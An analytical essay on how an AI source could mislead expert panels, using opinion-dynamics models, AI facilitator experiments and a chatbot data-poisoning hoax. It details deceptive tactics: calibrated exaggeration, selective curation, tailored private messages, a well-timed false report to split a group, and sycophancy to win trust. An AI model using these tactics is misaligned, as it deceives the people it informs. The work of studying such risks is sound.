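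Under this rule, a careful liar can still earn points. If a doctor correctly believes that the company's drug works half the time, and batches contain 100 patients, the company keeps earning points from her as long as its reports average less than about 60%. With batches of 500, the limit is about 54%. Honest colleagues earn points faster, so the company's share still shrinks, but slowly. An AI source that knew the rule could adjust its exaggeration to stay under the limit, and when the true difference between two treatments is one percentage point, a small exaggeration may be enough to mislead.

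The remedy also works less well on doctors whom the company reached early. In some runs, a minority kept listening to the company because its inflated results had already shaped what they expected to see. The t-score compares a report with the doctor's own beliefs, and she has no independent way to check those beliefs. A clinician who had relied on an AI since medical school might find its reports normal and her colleagues' honest results odd. Even so, Holman and Bruner report that groups using this rule virtually never converged on the worse drug.

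### Averaging opinions

So far the members have exchanged results, but people often exchange only conclusions. For example, a clinician might tell the panel that she is 80% sure B is better without going through her cases.

The usual model for this comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who proposed it in 1974 as a way for experts to agree on a probability. In each round, every member replaces her opinion with a weighted average of the opinions she hears, including her own:

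$$x_i(t+1)=\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Here x is an opinion between 0 and 1, and w_ij is the weight that member i gives to member j. Each member's weights add up to 1. A stubborn agent gives all its weight to itself, so its opinion never changes.

Suppose the AI always reports 0, meaning that B is certainly not better, and every clinician gives it 5% of her weight. In each round, 5% of a clinician's new opinion comes from the AI, and the other 95% comes from an average of the clinicians' current opinions, which can't be further from 0 than the furthest of them. The largest distance from 0 therefore shrinks by at least 5% per round. After t rounds, at most 0.95^t of it remains, which is 49% after 14 rounds and 10% after 45.

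If all ten clinicians start at .8, their opinions fall to .39 after 14 rounds and .08 after 45. Their opinions drop below .5 in the tenth round, when clinicians who acted on them would stop using B.

Giving the AI less attention only delays this. If just one of the ten clinicians listens to it, with the same 5% weight, and the clinicians otherwise weigh one another equally, the panel's average falls by 0.5% a round instead of 5%. It then takes about 138 rounds to halve, but it still ends at 0. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) states the general theorem that if a group has only one stubborn agent, and that agent influences every member directly or through others, the whole group ends up with the agent's opinion, whatever the members first believed.

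Rajabi, Talebzadehhosseini and Garibay (2020), in *Resistance of communities against disinformation*, simulated a similar process with 96 ordinary agents and four "conspirators" who never changed their false opinion. The average belief always reached the false value. This happened faster when the conspirators had more central positions and more slowly when the typical path between two agents was longer, although both correlations were fairly weak. The paper presents its results as evidence that connectedness protects a community, but longer paths mean a less connected network, so the data seem to support the opposite conclusion.

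### Members who hold on to their first view

In DeGroot's model, a member's initial view has no direct effect on her opinion after the first round. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen changed this in *Social influence and opinions* (1990). In their model, each member's initial view directly affects her opinion in every round, alongside what she hears from others. DeGroot's model is the limiting case in which the weight on the initial view shrinks to zero.

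Suppose every clinician starts at u and keeps a weight s on that view. Of the remaining weight, a share w goes to the AI, which always reports a, and the rest goes to fellow clinicians. When opinions stop changing, everyone holds the same value x, which must reproduce itself:

$$x = s\,u+(1-s)\,[\,w\,a+(1-w)\,x\,]$$

Collecting the terms in x gives

$$x=\frac{s\,u+(1-s)\,w\,a}{s+(1-s)\,w}$$

If each clinician puts 20% of their weight on an initial view of .8, and 5% of the remaining weight on an AI that always reports 0, the panel settles at .16/.24, or about .67. It gets within .01 of that value in ten rounds. If the AI instead gets 5% of each clinician's total weight, the panel settles at .64.

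*Wiser than the Wisest of Crowds* (2024) calculates the end point another way, by tracing an opinion back to its origin. At each step, there is a 20% chance that a clinician's opinion comes from her own initial view, a 4% chance that it comes from the AI, and a 76% chance that it comes from a clinician whose opinion must also be traced. The search ends at an initial view five times as often as at the AI, so the panel keeps five-sixths of its original .8. The weight that clinicians give one another affects how long the search takes, but not how often it ends at each source, which depends only on the ratio of 20 to 4.

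The table shows where a panel that starts at .8 settles for other weights:

| Weight on own initial view | AI gets 5% of the rest | AI gets 15% | AI gets 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | .41 | .21 | .12 |
| 10% | .55 | .34 | .22 |
| 20% | .67 | .50 | .36 |
| 50% | .76 | .70 | .62 |

Even slight attachment to a first view makes a large difference, but a panel that relies heavily on the AI can still end up below .5.

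Members who start with different views also end with different views. If the clinicians' initial views average .8 but range from .6 to 1, and they weigh one another equally, their final opinions range from about .63 to .71. Friedkin and Johnsen wanted to show that a single process of influence could explain both conformity and lasting disagreement. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, experiments have since supported the model in small and medium-sized groups, while many other models of opinion lack such support.

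This protection depends on the clinicians forming their initial views before they read the AI's briefing. Otherwise they would be holding on to the AI's opinion, and honest colleagues would find it just as hard to change their minds. Initial views can also be wrong, and a panel that holds on to them corrects its mistakes more slowly.

### Two sources that disagree

A stubborn agent with the opposing view also stops the AI from bringing the rest of the group to its position. If the AI stays at 0, one clinician stays at 1, and the other clinicians each give 5% of their weight to each of the two, the others settle at .5. If they instead give the stubborn clinician 15% and the AI still gets 5%, they settle at .75.

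Opinions settle in this case because everyone updates together in regular rounds. In *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010) studied what happens when people meet in pairs at random times and move part of the way towards the opinion of the person they have just met. They proved that if two stubborn agents with different opinions both influence someone, even indirectly, her opinion keeps fluctuating and never comes into lasting agreement with anybody else's. If all the stubborn agents who influence her share one opinion, hers converges to it.

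In the simplest example, one person meets two sources equally often, one whose opinion is always 0 and one whose opinion is always 1. After each meeting, her opinion moves halfway toward that source's. In the long run, her opinion is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and it keeps returning close to both ends no matter how many meetings she has had.

Her average opinion over time is predictable, and depends on the network:

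- **Line.** With a source at each end, a person's average depends on her distance from each. Two people standing between sources at 0 and 1 average one-third and two-thirds.
- **Star.** If one source is the hub, everyone ends up with its opinion, because the rival source has no way past it. If both sources are on the outside, everyone averages the midpoint.
- **Two cliques joined by one link.** Take two groups of six in which everybody knows everybody, with one source in each. Ordinary members average 90% of the way to their own group's source, and the two people who hold the link average 80%. In larger groups the division is sharper.

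On the panel, one clinician who refuses to give up the truth can therefore prevent a false consensus, but the others may never settle on an answer. A source that only wanted to delay a decision could cause this deliberately. An operator with two AI members could have them argue opposite sides, and neither would need to persuade anybody. Acemoglu and colleagues don't discuss that tactic, but it follows from their theorem if the members average what they hear.

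### Influence that doesn't shrink as the group grows

An AI member can spoil a large group's judgement without being completely stubborn, or even dishonest. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) considers honest members who each start with the truth plus an independent random error. A plain average of these opinions would approach the truth as the group grew, because the errors would cancel. DeGroot's members instead reach a consensus that is a weighted average of their starting opinions, and a member's influence is the weight of her starting opinion in that average.

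Golub and Jackson prove that a growing crowd becomes wise, meaning that its consensus approaches the truth, if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero. If one member's influence stays above some fixed level, that member's error continues to affect the consensus however large the crowd grows.

Suppose again that everyone gives an AI 5% of their weight, but let the AI listen too. If it gives itself a weight T and shares the rest among the others, its influence is

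$$\frac{.05}{1.05-T}$$

An AI that relies entirely on other people's opinions has an influence of about 5%. If it gives its own opinion 95% of the weight, its influence is 50%, and if it ignores everyone else, its influence is 100%. The formula doesn't include group size, so adding honest members wouldn't change these figures.

When members divide their attention equally and all links run both ways, a member's influence is her share of all the links. In a star network where people also count their own opinions, the hub that everyone else listens to keeps about a third of the influence, however large the network becomes. More generally, the crowd can't be wise if some group of limited size gets at least a minimum share of everybody's attention, directly or through others. A popular AI system could easily get that much attention, and its honest mistakes would then remain in the consensus along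 with any deliberate ones.

### A minority that ignores the evidence

In the averaging models, members receive no new evidence after the start. *Influence and seepage* (Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues, 2019) presents a model in which evidence keeps arriving and a minority refuses to accept it. The model is about climate change and uses real global temperature records from 1950 to 2017.

A thousand agents, some of them scientists and the rest contrarians, start out only 1% confident that the climate is warming. Each year every agent fits a trend line to recent temperatures and updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds on warming by

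$$10^{\,\beta-S}$$

where β is the slope of the line in degrees per year and S is the agent's bias. Scientists have no bias and in the main experiments look at the last 15 years. Contrarians look at the last three and have a bias of .015. With a slope of .02, a scientist multiplies her odds by 1.05 and a contrarian by only 1.01. Agents also receive trends from one another five times a year, and each interprets them with her own bias. Another thousand agents represent the public. They see no temperatures and hear only other people's interpretations.

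Even agents who considered only three years of data came to accept warming when the bias was absent, so looking at short periods didn't sustain denial by itself. When the bias was included, contrarians rejected warming for the whole period, although most of the messages they received came from scientists.

The scientists always reached the right answer. Contrarians had almost no effect when they made up 3% of the group and 3% of those communicating. Larger or more vocal minorities delayed the scientists' agreement but never prevented it. As Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge, this probably understates the harm, because the contrarians pass on their trend lines to scientists before applying the bias. A deceptive AI would have no reason to leave the bias out of what it shares.

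The public was more vulnerable. It was still eventually convinced when contrarians made up 20% of the group and supplied 20% of the messages. It remained unconvinced only when contrarians' share of the messages exceeded their share of the group, up to half of all messages. During the warming decades, contrarian messages were mostly close to neutral, so much of their effect probably came from displacing scientists' messages. An AI system that answers a large share of the public's questions could have the same effect without arguing strongly for anything.

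The simulation doesn't reproduce public opinion very well. Real Americans accepted climate change much earlier than the simulated ones did, and the model leaves out politics and the credibility of sources. Its result for scientists is more useful here because it differs so much from what averaging would predict. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a committed minority of 10% can overturn a majority, and experiments in which about 25% can. Their simulated contrarians never overturned the majority, and they think this is because the scientists had independent evidence.

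### Why the two kinds of model disagree

In DeGroot's model, a single AI that never changes its position eventually draws the whole group to that position, provided that members give it any weight above zero and no opponent is equally stubborn. Members contribute what they know only at the start, and each round of averaging dilutes it, while the AI contributes its position again every round. In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, members also contribute their initial views every round, so they can stay at .67 instead of adopting the AI's position.

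In a Bayesian model, the outcome depends on how much evidence each side adds. When all ten clinicians are using B in batches of ten, and its true success rate is .55, their combined results add an average of 2.0 to everyone's log-odds each round. A false report of 4 successes in 10 subtracts 0.40. The AI would need five such reports a round to cancel the honest results. With fewer, it would usually only slow the panel down.

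But if every clinician falls below .5 and gives up B, the honest results stop while the AI's reports continue. Holman and Bruner's doctors have a milder version of this problem, since they stop testing the company's drug whenever they correctly decide against it. The climate scientists don't have this problem, because new temperature readings arrive every year whatever they believe.

The effect of an honest member's stubbornness also depends on how the group learns. Golub and Jackson point out that when people learn from the results of one another's choices, someone who obstinately keeps using an option can help everyone, because her neighbours see how well it works. A clinician who kept prescribing B after the others had given up could help her colleagues in this way. In an averaging group, they would learn only that she still believed in B, and they would move towards her just as readily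 if she were wrong.

A panel could fit either description, depending on how it runs its meetings. If the clinicians compare patient counts, an AI member has to keep producing convincing false results to outweigh the real ones. If they instead state how confident they are and revise their answers after hearing everyone else's, the AI needs no results and can repeat the same answer at each meeting.

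## When the group's evidence passes through one AI

When panel members compare their own patient counts, those counts can outweigh many false reports. But comparing counts takes time, and busy clinicians may hand the job to the AI. They might also ask it to search the literature or chair the meeting. The AI then becomes a curator, and the members see only what it passes on. Unlike an outside source that shares selected results, a curator doesn't have to compete with what its listeners hear directly from scientists.

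### Reporting both sides

Weatherall and colleagues modelled a curator who doesn't intend to deceive. From 1949 to 1987, under the Fairness Doctrine, the US Federal Communications Commission required broadcasters to cover controversial topics in a balanced way. The tobacco industry used this policy to insist on airtime for research that suited the industry. In the model, a "fair" journalist sees every scientist's results, and the listeners hear only from the journalist. In each round, the journalist reports one randomly chosen result that favours B and one that favours A. If either side has no favourable result that round, the journalist repeats its most recent favourable result.

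The simulations compared fair reporting with two other rules, under which the journalist shares either two results picked at random or every result. Fair reporting never helped the listeners. When the scientists reached agreement on B, the listeners' beliefs were in many settings much less accurate than under the other two rules. Their beliefs still drifted towards the truth, because B is better, so the average result in its favour is a little stronger than the average result against it.

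We can calculate the delay for the earlier case, with B at .55 and ten scientists each testing it on ten patients. One unit is again one success or failure, worth 0.20 in log-odds. The average result for B has 3.55 more successes than failures, and the average result against it has 3.03 more failures than successes, so each balanced pair moves a listener by only about half a unit. The table shows the average number of rounds for a listener who starts at .25.

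| What the curator passes on each round | Average change | Rounds to pass .5 | Rounds to reach .99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten results | +10 units | 1 | 3 |
| Two results at random | +2 units | 3 | 15 |
| One random result for each side | +0.5 units | 11 | 54 |
| The weakest result for B and the strongest against it | −1.9 units | never | never |

The last row shows a malicious curator. Like the fair journalist, it reports one real result for each side, but it chooses which ones. From ten batches, it can nearly always pick one with 6 successes, which barely favours B, and usually one with 3 or fewer, which counts more strongly against B. After ten rounds, the listener's credence in B has fallen from .25 to below .01.

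The rule about repeating old results also causes trouble, because listeners update on the same result more than once. If B succeeds 70% of the time, then in about six rounds out of ten none of the ten scientists gets a result against it, and the fair journalist has to bring back an old one. The clearer the evidence is, the more often a rule of balance forces the curator to recycle the same few results against B. An AI instructed to give both sides of every question could do this without anybody intending it.

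Weatherall and colleagues also modeled a journalist who published only surprising results. In some settings the listeners ended up believing the falsehood, but this depended so much on the size of the trials that the researchers called the results ambiguous. Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall (2023) studied other habits of science reporting in *The Best Paper You'll Read Today*. They simulated readers with and without confirmation bias, and found that standard journalistic practices can significantly distort public belief. According to the paper, the public's existing errors can also make the reporting worse. An AI that learns which summaries its users like might have the same problem.

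All these curators pass on results intact, but a language model that writes a summary may alter, omit or add information, as *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) points out. The paper also cites earlier work in which altered headlines influenced group decisions.

### An AI that learns from the group it informs

A curator can also summarise what the members think, instead of what they found. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI of this kind to DeGroot's averaging model. As in the work on wise crowds, each member starts with the truth plus an independent random error. After that nobody receives any new evidence, and each round works like this:

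1. The AI takes a weighted average of the members' opinions. The weights, called training weights, represent how much of its training data comes from each member.
2. It mixes that average with its own previous output.
3. Each member mixes the AI's output with the opinions she hears from colleagues.

In symbols, with a for the AI's output and x for a member's opinion,

$$a(t+1)=\rho\,a(t)+(1-\rho)\sum_i \alpha_i x_i(t)$$

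$$x_i(t+1)=(1-\beta_i)\sum_j w_{ij}x_j(t)+\beta_i\,a(t)$$

Here α_i is the training weight on member i, and β_i is how much she relies on the AI. The AI changes slowly when ρ is close to 1 and follows the group's current opinion when ρ is close to 0. Its first output is a weighted average of the members' starting opinions.

Everyone ends up with the same opinion. The best the group could do is the plain average of all the starting opinions, and the paper calls the distance between that and the actual consensus the learning gap. The AI helps if it makes the gap smaller. The first theorem gives the consensus exactly:

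$$x^{*}=\frac{1}{1+z\mathbf{1}}\,(\alpha+zW)\,x(0),\qquad z=(1-\rho)\,\alpha\,\bigl(I-(I-\mathrm{Diag}(\beta))W\bigr)^{-1}$$

W is the table of weights that members give one another, and z**1** is the sum of the entries of z. The formula splits the consensus into the AI's first output, which has weight 1/(1 + z**1**), and the members' opinions after one round of talking among themselves, which have the remaining weight.

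Most of the results concern two groups of unequal size whose members talk mainly within their own group. Suppose six of the ten clinicians work at one hospital and four at another. Each clinician is five times as likely to be linked to a colleague at the same hospital as to one at the other. The larger hospital should get 60% of the influence, but without any AI it gets 66%, because its members mostly hear one another.

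In the next case, both hospitals also consult an AI that weighs all ten clinicians equally. The larger hospital gives the AI 5% of its attention, and the smaller hospital gives it 50%. If the AI updates fast (ρ = .1), the larger hospital's influence rises to 71%, which is further from the ideal than without the AI. This happens because the smaller hospital has replaced much of its own discussion with AI output that already reflects the majority's view. If the AI updates slowly (ρ = .98), the larger hospital's influence is 61%, close to the ideal, because the AI's output still mostly reflects the views it took in before clinicians in either hospital began repeating one another's views.

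The paper's main theorem generalises this. An AI's designers don't know exactly how divided its users are or which of them rely on it most, so Acemoglu and colleagues look for training weights that reduce the learning gap across a range of possibilities. They prove that such weights exist if the AI updates more slowly than a threshold speed, and that essentially none exist if it updates faster.

Two further results show that an AI built with good intentions can still do harm. If the training data leans too far towards the majority, the AI always does harm, and it does more as the groups mix less. For the two hospitals, "too far" means a weight above 69% on the larger one. Training data that leans towards the minority helps only when the groups are moderately separated, at least when members rely on the AI lightly. If the groups mix freely, the AI overcorrects, and if they hardly talk to each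 other, nothing limits the minority's influence.

The paper then compares one AI for everybody with several specialised ones. Suppose the first hospital has first-hand knowledge of survival and the second has first-hand knowledge of side effects. One AI learns about survival only from the first hospital, and another learns about side effects only from the second. Each hospital relies more than the other on the AI that covers its own subject. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the group then learns more about both subjects than it would without AI. If a single AI with one set of training weights replaces the two, the group learns less about at least one subject, because any weight that suits survival is wrong for side effects.

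I find it hard to say how far this carries.

The model gives the specialised AIs an advantage by specifying from the start whom each should learn from. It also gives people who know nothing about a subject a starting opinion of zero, whereas real people might have no opinion at all.

Acemoglu and colleagues study how an AI can distort what a group already thinks, not how it can deceive the group. The AI in their paper has no aim of its own, and they distinguish their work from models of stubborn agents. The AI's output is always an average of what people believe, so if every clinician's initial belief is between .6 and 1, the consensus must also lie in that range.

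The formula still gives some idea of what a deceptive AI could do in the same position. Suppose all ten clinicians start at .8, but the AI lies by giving 0 as its first output, then averages opinions truthfully. With the same attention as before, the fast AI's single lie pulls the panel down to .68. The slow AI's lie pulls it down to .09, because the slow AI keeps repeating its first output. So although slow updating protects a group from its own echoes, it also preserves an initial falsehood.

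An AI could also mislead the panel without misreporting anyone's views. If it described "what the panel thinks" by counting only the four clinicians at the smaller hospital, their influence would rise from 34% to 63% with fast updating and to 97% with slow updating. To make B fail, the AI would only need to find four clinicians who honestly disliked it and count only their views.

Even an honest AI can narrow what a group explores. O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, simulated 100 researchers who search for good combinations of methods and can ask an AI for part of a solution. When the AI drew its suggestions from the best performers without tailoring them to each researcher, the researchers converged sooner and settled on worse solutions in the long run. Tailored suggestions worked best when researchers asked rarely.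 When they asked often, the community did best if only half its members had the AI, because the others kept exploring. For the panel, that might mean leaving a few clinicians to read the literature themselves.

### An AI that runs the discussion

Two experiments at Google DeepMind provide evidence from real groups. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, put 879 participants into groups of three to divide a total of $7,200 in real money among charities. In each of three rounds, members privately split a budget among three charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, then split it again. Groups that agreed more had more say over where the money went.

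The smaller study, with 204 people, compared three AI models as facilitators. The larger study, with 675, compared two styles of facilitator with no facilitator. One facilitator summarised the discussion, while the other stepped in when it detected a problem, such as agreement without reasons or a member who stayed silent. Both had instructions to stay neutral and add no ideas of their own.

Neither style significantly increased agreement. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose by 28.9 points in discussions without an AI, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the other facilitator. Agreement had little room to rise further, since at least half of the groups without an AI ended in complete agreement.

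The groups' decisions did change. The Global Fund for Women received 3.8 percentage points less with the summariser and 5.5 points less with the other facilitator. Each round had three charities, so the average share was 33 points, and the larger shift was about a sixth of that. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis as a main test. Two facilitators and nine charities make 18 comparisons, and about one of them would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. But chance doesn't easily explain these two shifts, which both had p-values below .001.

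Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues think the facilitators did this by restating splits that members had proposed. An unusual proposal gained influence when the AI repeated it as a set of numbers for the group to consider. In an average discussion, the summariser wrote 186 words and the three people together wrote 128, so what it chose to repeat made up a large part of what everyone read.

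When asked to compare the rounds, participants clearly preferred the ones with an AI facilitator, and many said it had made the discussion more inclusive. Yet messages were no more evenly spread among members, and straight after each round, participants rated how well others had heard them at 4.4 out of 5 with an AI and 4.5 without. People who cared more about the outcome were also more likely to want a facilitator. A group could therefore be satisfied with a moderator that was steering it, and the members with the most at stake might be the most eager to keep it.

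These facilitators weren't trying to steer anyone, and there is no correct way to divide charity money, so the experiments can't show how far a moderator could push a group towards a false belief. A deceptive moderator could choose which proposals to repeat and might have an effect larger than 5.5 points, though members would be more likely to notice a pattern over many meetings.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether AI facilitators help. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that they can improve a group's performance. Parisi and colleagues cite *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) as evidence that the improvement may not be reliable. That experiment involved 281 groups whose members held different and partly adversarial information.

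### A different message for each member

A facilitator can divide a group much more easily by answering members privately than by posting to the whole group, because private answers leave no record that everybody can check.

Suppose the panel is undecided at .5, and ten batches of ten patients arrive from other hospitals, with B's true success rate at .55. On average, about five batches favour B and between two and three count against it. The AI shows half of the clinicians only the favourable batches and the other half only the unfavourable ones. The first half's confidence in B rises to about .97, and the second half's falls to about .17. If the clinicians pooled all the batches they had received, they would all move to about .88, so the split lasts only while they exchange conclusions instead of evidence, or don't talk at all.

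A curator could also divide a group by choosing what it discusses. In *When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with everyday moral dilemmas. They had 200 people each answer 300 yes-or-no questions, then used the answers to train a small language model to imitate each person. The imitations were crude, predicting a person's choices 63% of the time, compared with 60% for a model trained on the group as a whole.

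The researchers then paired people and picked dilemmas on which the two models trained to imitate them disagreed. The real people disagreed on 43% of these dilemmas, compared with 37% of those picked by a model without that training. The trained models had a larger advantage in predicting who would take which side. When a pair disagreed, each person took the predicted side 77% of the time, compared with 48% for the untrained model, which is about chance. Multiplying the two rates shows that the trained models predicted the exact split correctly on about 33% of dilemmas, and the untrained model on about 18%.

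Deng and colleagues describe this as manipulating human choices, which seems too strong. Both members of a pair read the same dilemma, and nothing suggests that either changed her mind. The models found disagreements that already existed. A curator that sets a group's agenda could still exploit such disagreements. It could have a panel that agrees on most things spend its meeting on the two questions that divide it, and a fairly weak model of each member would be enough to find those questions. In this line of work, nobody has yet shown that private messages, each written to push one member in a chosen direction, produce a lasting split in a real group.

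People may resist an AI that messages them privately. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, an AI facilitator addressed some groups as a whole and wrote to each member separately in others. Participants preferred the shared facilitator on nearly every measure, and some who received separate messages complained that members were getting different responses. But these participants knew that the messages differed. Ten clinicians who each ask a chatbot their own question would expect different answers and have less reason to compare them.

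### A curator that others deceive

Outsiders can use an AI curator to mislead a group even if the AI has no deceptive aim, as the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed on 15 March 2026. For its annual consumer rights programme, CCTV arranged for someone to make up a smart wristband called the Apollo-9, with "quantum-entanglement sensors" and a battery life to match a black hole. An industry insider then wrote and published articles about it using Liqing, a program anyone could buy on a Chinese shopping site. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) reports that the articles included reviews by invented customers and praise from invented experts.

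The trade calls this generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing web pages so that chatbots will pick them up. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that two mainstream AI models began recommending the wristband within hours after just over a dozen articles were uploaded. Three days later, several platforms were recommending it, according to China Media Project. ByteDance said that such systems didn't affect its chatbot, Doubao, and Alibaba said that the core reasoning of its Qwen model was unaffected.

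The broadcast exposed the hoax to a national audience, and most chatbots soon corrected their answers, but some users were still getting the recommendation a day later, according to The Star's *When 'poisoned' AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026). The same article describes a boiler maker that paid for six months of GEO and appeared at the top of chatbots' lists during that time, helped by articles posted from thousands of accounts. It puts the Chinese GEO industry at almost 35 billion yuan in 2025, though much of that work may be ordinary marketing. In August, Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) described the risk from GEO abuse as growing sharply.

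The wristband was an easy case because no honest pages about it existed to contradict the planted ones. A researcher quoted in The Star says chatbots are easiest to manipulate on niche topics where they have little data. A treatment with hundreds of published trials would be harder to misrepresent this way, but a new drug with two small trials might not be.

The demonstration also shows only that chatbots repeated the claims, not that many people believed them. But a group that relies on one AI to select its evidence loses the check that separate searches provide. If ten clinicians searched separately, some might find the planted pages and others might not, and their disagreement would give them a reason to look closer. If all ten ask the same AI, they may all get the same false answer and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

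## How distrust turns a false report into a lasting split

A false report usually matters less as honest evidence accumulates, unless the person who believed it also stops listening to the colleagues who could correct her. O'Connor and Weatherall built their model of scientific polarization to show how this can happen in a group where nobody is stubborn, biased or dishonest.

Chronic Lyme disease is a real example of such a split. Doctors agree that ticks spread Lyme and that a short course of antibiotics usually helps, but they disagree about whether the infection can survive that treatment and whether long courses do any good. Doctors who favour long courses cite macaques that still tested positive after intense treatment, while mainstream doctors cite randomised trials in which long courses brought no benefit. Both sides see patients, read the same articles and seem to want the patients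 to get better, but each discounts the other's evidence. Mainstream doctors regard their opponents as quacks, and the opponents think industry has swayed the mainstream researchers. By the 1990s Allen Steere, the rheumatologist who first identified the disease, was getting death threats from patients.

### Discounting a result because of who reports it

Members of the group still choose between A and B, and everyone still shares results with everyone else. The only change is that a member is not sure a colleague's result is real, and she is less sure the further apart their credences are.

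Bayes' rule in its ordinary form assumes that the evidence definitely occurred, so O'Connor and Weatherall use a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey for evidence that is uncertain:

$$P_f(H)=P(H\mid E)\,P_f(E)+P(H\mid \text{not } E)\,\bigl(1-P_f(E)\bigr)$$

H is the claim that B is better, and E is the reported result. The member works out what she would believe if the result were real and what she would believe if it weren't, then averages the two according to how likely she thinks each is. Her confidence that the result is real, P_f(E), comes from a second formula:

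$$P_f(E)=1-\min(1,\;d\cdot m)\,\bigl(1-P(E)\bigr)$$

P(E) is the probability she would have given the result before anyone reported it, and d is the distance between her credence and the reporter's. The distrust multiplier, m, sets how fast trust falls as d grows. When d is 0, she is certain that the result is real. When d·m reaches 1, the report does not change her confidence in the result.

The two formulas combine into something simpler. Putting the second into the first and collecting terms gives

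$$\text{new credence}=\text{old credence}+(1-d\cdot m)\times(\text{shift under full trust})$$

for any d·m up to 1. Suppose m is 2, a clinician is at .55 and a colleague at .95 reports an average batch of ten patients. With full trust, the batch would take her from .55 to .60. Since d·m is .8, she moves a fifth of that distance, to .56. Her own results are at distance 0, so they always count in full.

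This discounting can feed on itself. O'Connor and Weatherall describe two agents at .6 and .3. The first tests B on ten patients, gets seven successes and rises to .88. The second also moves towards B, but only to .45. Both have learned from the same good result, and the gap between them has grown from .30 to .43, so the second agent will discount the next result more heavily. (These figures fit m = 2, at which the discount rises from 60% to 86%.)

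In a second version of the model, which O'Connor and Weatherall call anti-updating, distrust can go further. The formula drops the cap on d·m:

$$P_f(E)=\max\bigl(0,\;1-d\cdot m\,(1-P(E))\bigr)$$

Once d·m passes 1, a colleague's report makes the member think the reported result is less likely than she did before, so she moves away from whatever the colleague's evidence supports. She might react this way if she thought the colleague was trying to mislead her.

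### Honest groups that split

O'Connor and Weatherall simulated groups of 2 to 20, with success rates for B from .501 to .8, batches of 1 to 100 patients and values of m from 0 to 3. They ran each combination 1,000 times. All the networks were complete, and every member reported results honestly.

In the version where members ignore people they distrust, 10% of runs over all these settings ended in false consensus, 40% in true consensus and 50% in a split. The researchers warn against taking the percentages too seriously, because they depend on the choice of settings. But with m at 0, none of the runs would have ended in a split. This much division can therefore arise without a deceiver, so anyone who finds a divided group should be slow to blame one.

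A lasting split requires m above 1. At m = 1 or below, even the most sceptical member still learns a little from the most convinced one, so the group eventually agrees, though more slowly than without distrust. With six agents and B at .55, agreement took two or three times as long at m = 1, and part of the group could spend a long period rejecting what the rest had accepted.

As m rises above 1, splits become more common and more members end up with the false belief. Splits are less common when the difference between the treatments is large, because strong evidence raises members' credences before distrust sets in, but at high enough m nearly every run splits anyway. Anti-updating makes splits slightly more common and usually leaves more members with the false belief. It also causes the believers' good results to push the sceptics' credences below .01, whereas those credences stop at various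 values below .5 when members merely ignore each other.

The exact formula doesn't matter much. O'Connor and Weatherall got similar results from several other curves, as long as trust falls to zero at some distance. If a little influence always remains, the split eventually closes, but that can take so long that the group is divided for practical purposes.

### One report from a trusted AI

O'Connor and Weatherall's model has no deceiver. The following example, which is this report's own, adds one to the panel of ten clinicians.

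Suppose m = 2 and B succeeds with probability .55. Nine clinicians have reached .95 confidence in B, but the tenth, who has had bad luck with her own patients, is at .55. She still prescribes B, and because d·m is .8, she still learns something from the others. Without interference, she would probably come to agree with them.

The AI now shows her one average spurious batch, with about three more failures than successes. She trusts the AI completely, so the report takes her from .55 to about .40. Two things follow:

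1. She now thinks A is better, so she stops giving B to her patients and gets no new evidence about it herself.
2. Her distance from her colleagues is now .55, so d·m is 1.1 and their results no longer affect her.

Nothing else can change her mind, so she will stay at .40 even if the AI leaves, while her colleagues approach certainty. If she anti-updates, each good result that a colleague reports will instead lower her credence a little, starting with a drop from .400 to .395.

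The AI's timing matters. If she first sees her own and her colleagues' results for the round, and all are average, her confidence in B will be about .68. The same report would then lower it only to .54, and she would go on testing B. A batch with 3 successes in 10 would still lower it to .49, just low enough that her colleagues could no longer persuade her. About one honest batch in ten is that bad or worse, so the AI wouldn't have to invent it.

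The table shows how the example changes with m. The last column gives the number of average spurious reports needed to take a clinician from .55 to the point of no return, if nothing else moved her.

| m | Distance at which evidence stops counting | Credence below which near-certain colleagues can't reach her | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | no number is enough |
| 1.1 | .91 | .09 | 5 |
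| 1.5 | .67 | .33 | 2 |
| 2 | .50 | .50 | 1 |
| 3 | .33 | .50 (above this she tests B herself) | 1 |

At m = 1.1, the AI would have to send five reports against the opposing influence of nine colleagues, so it would probably fail. At m = 2 or more, it needs only one report, sent to the right person at the right moment. An AI that talks with every clinician would be well placed to identify that person.

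The example assumes that she trusts the AI completely, which under this rule means that the AI seems to share her view. A human colleague has one opinion, which everyone can see, so that colleague can't be close to everyone once the panel has started to divide. An AI that answers people privately can tell the clinician at .55 that the evidence leans slightly towards B, and tell the others that the evidence is overwhelming. Its apparent opinion is then at distance 0 from each of theirs, so the formula has each of them trust it fully.

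An AI might not have to deceive anyone to get into this position. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants gave about 9% higher quality ratings to responses from an AI that affirmed their views than to responses from one that didn't. Developers who tune an AI to please its users may therefore give it the trust it would need to deceive those users later.

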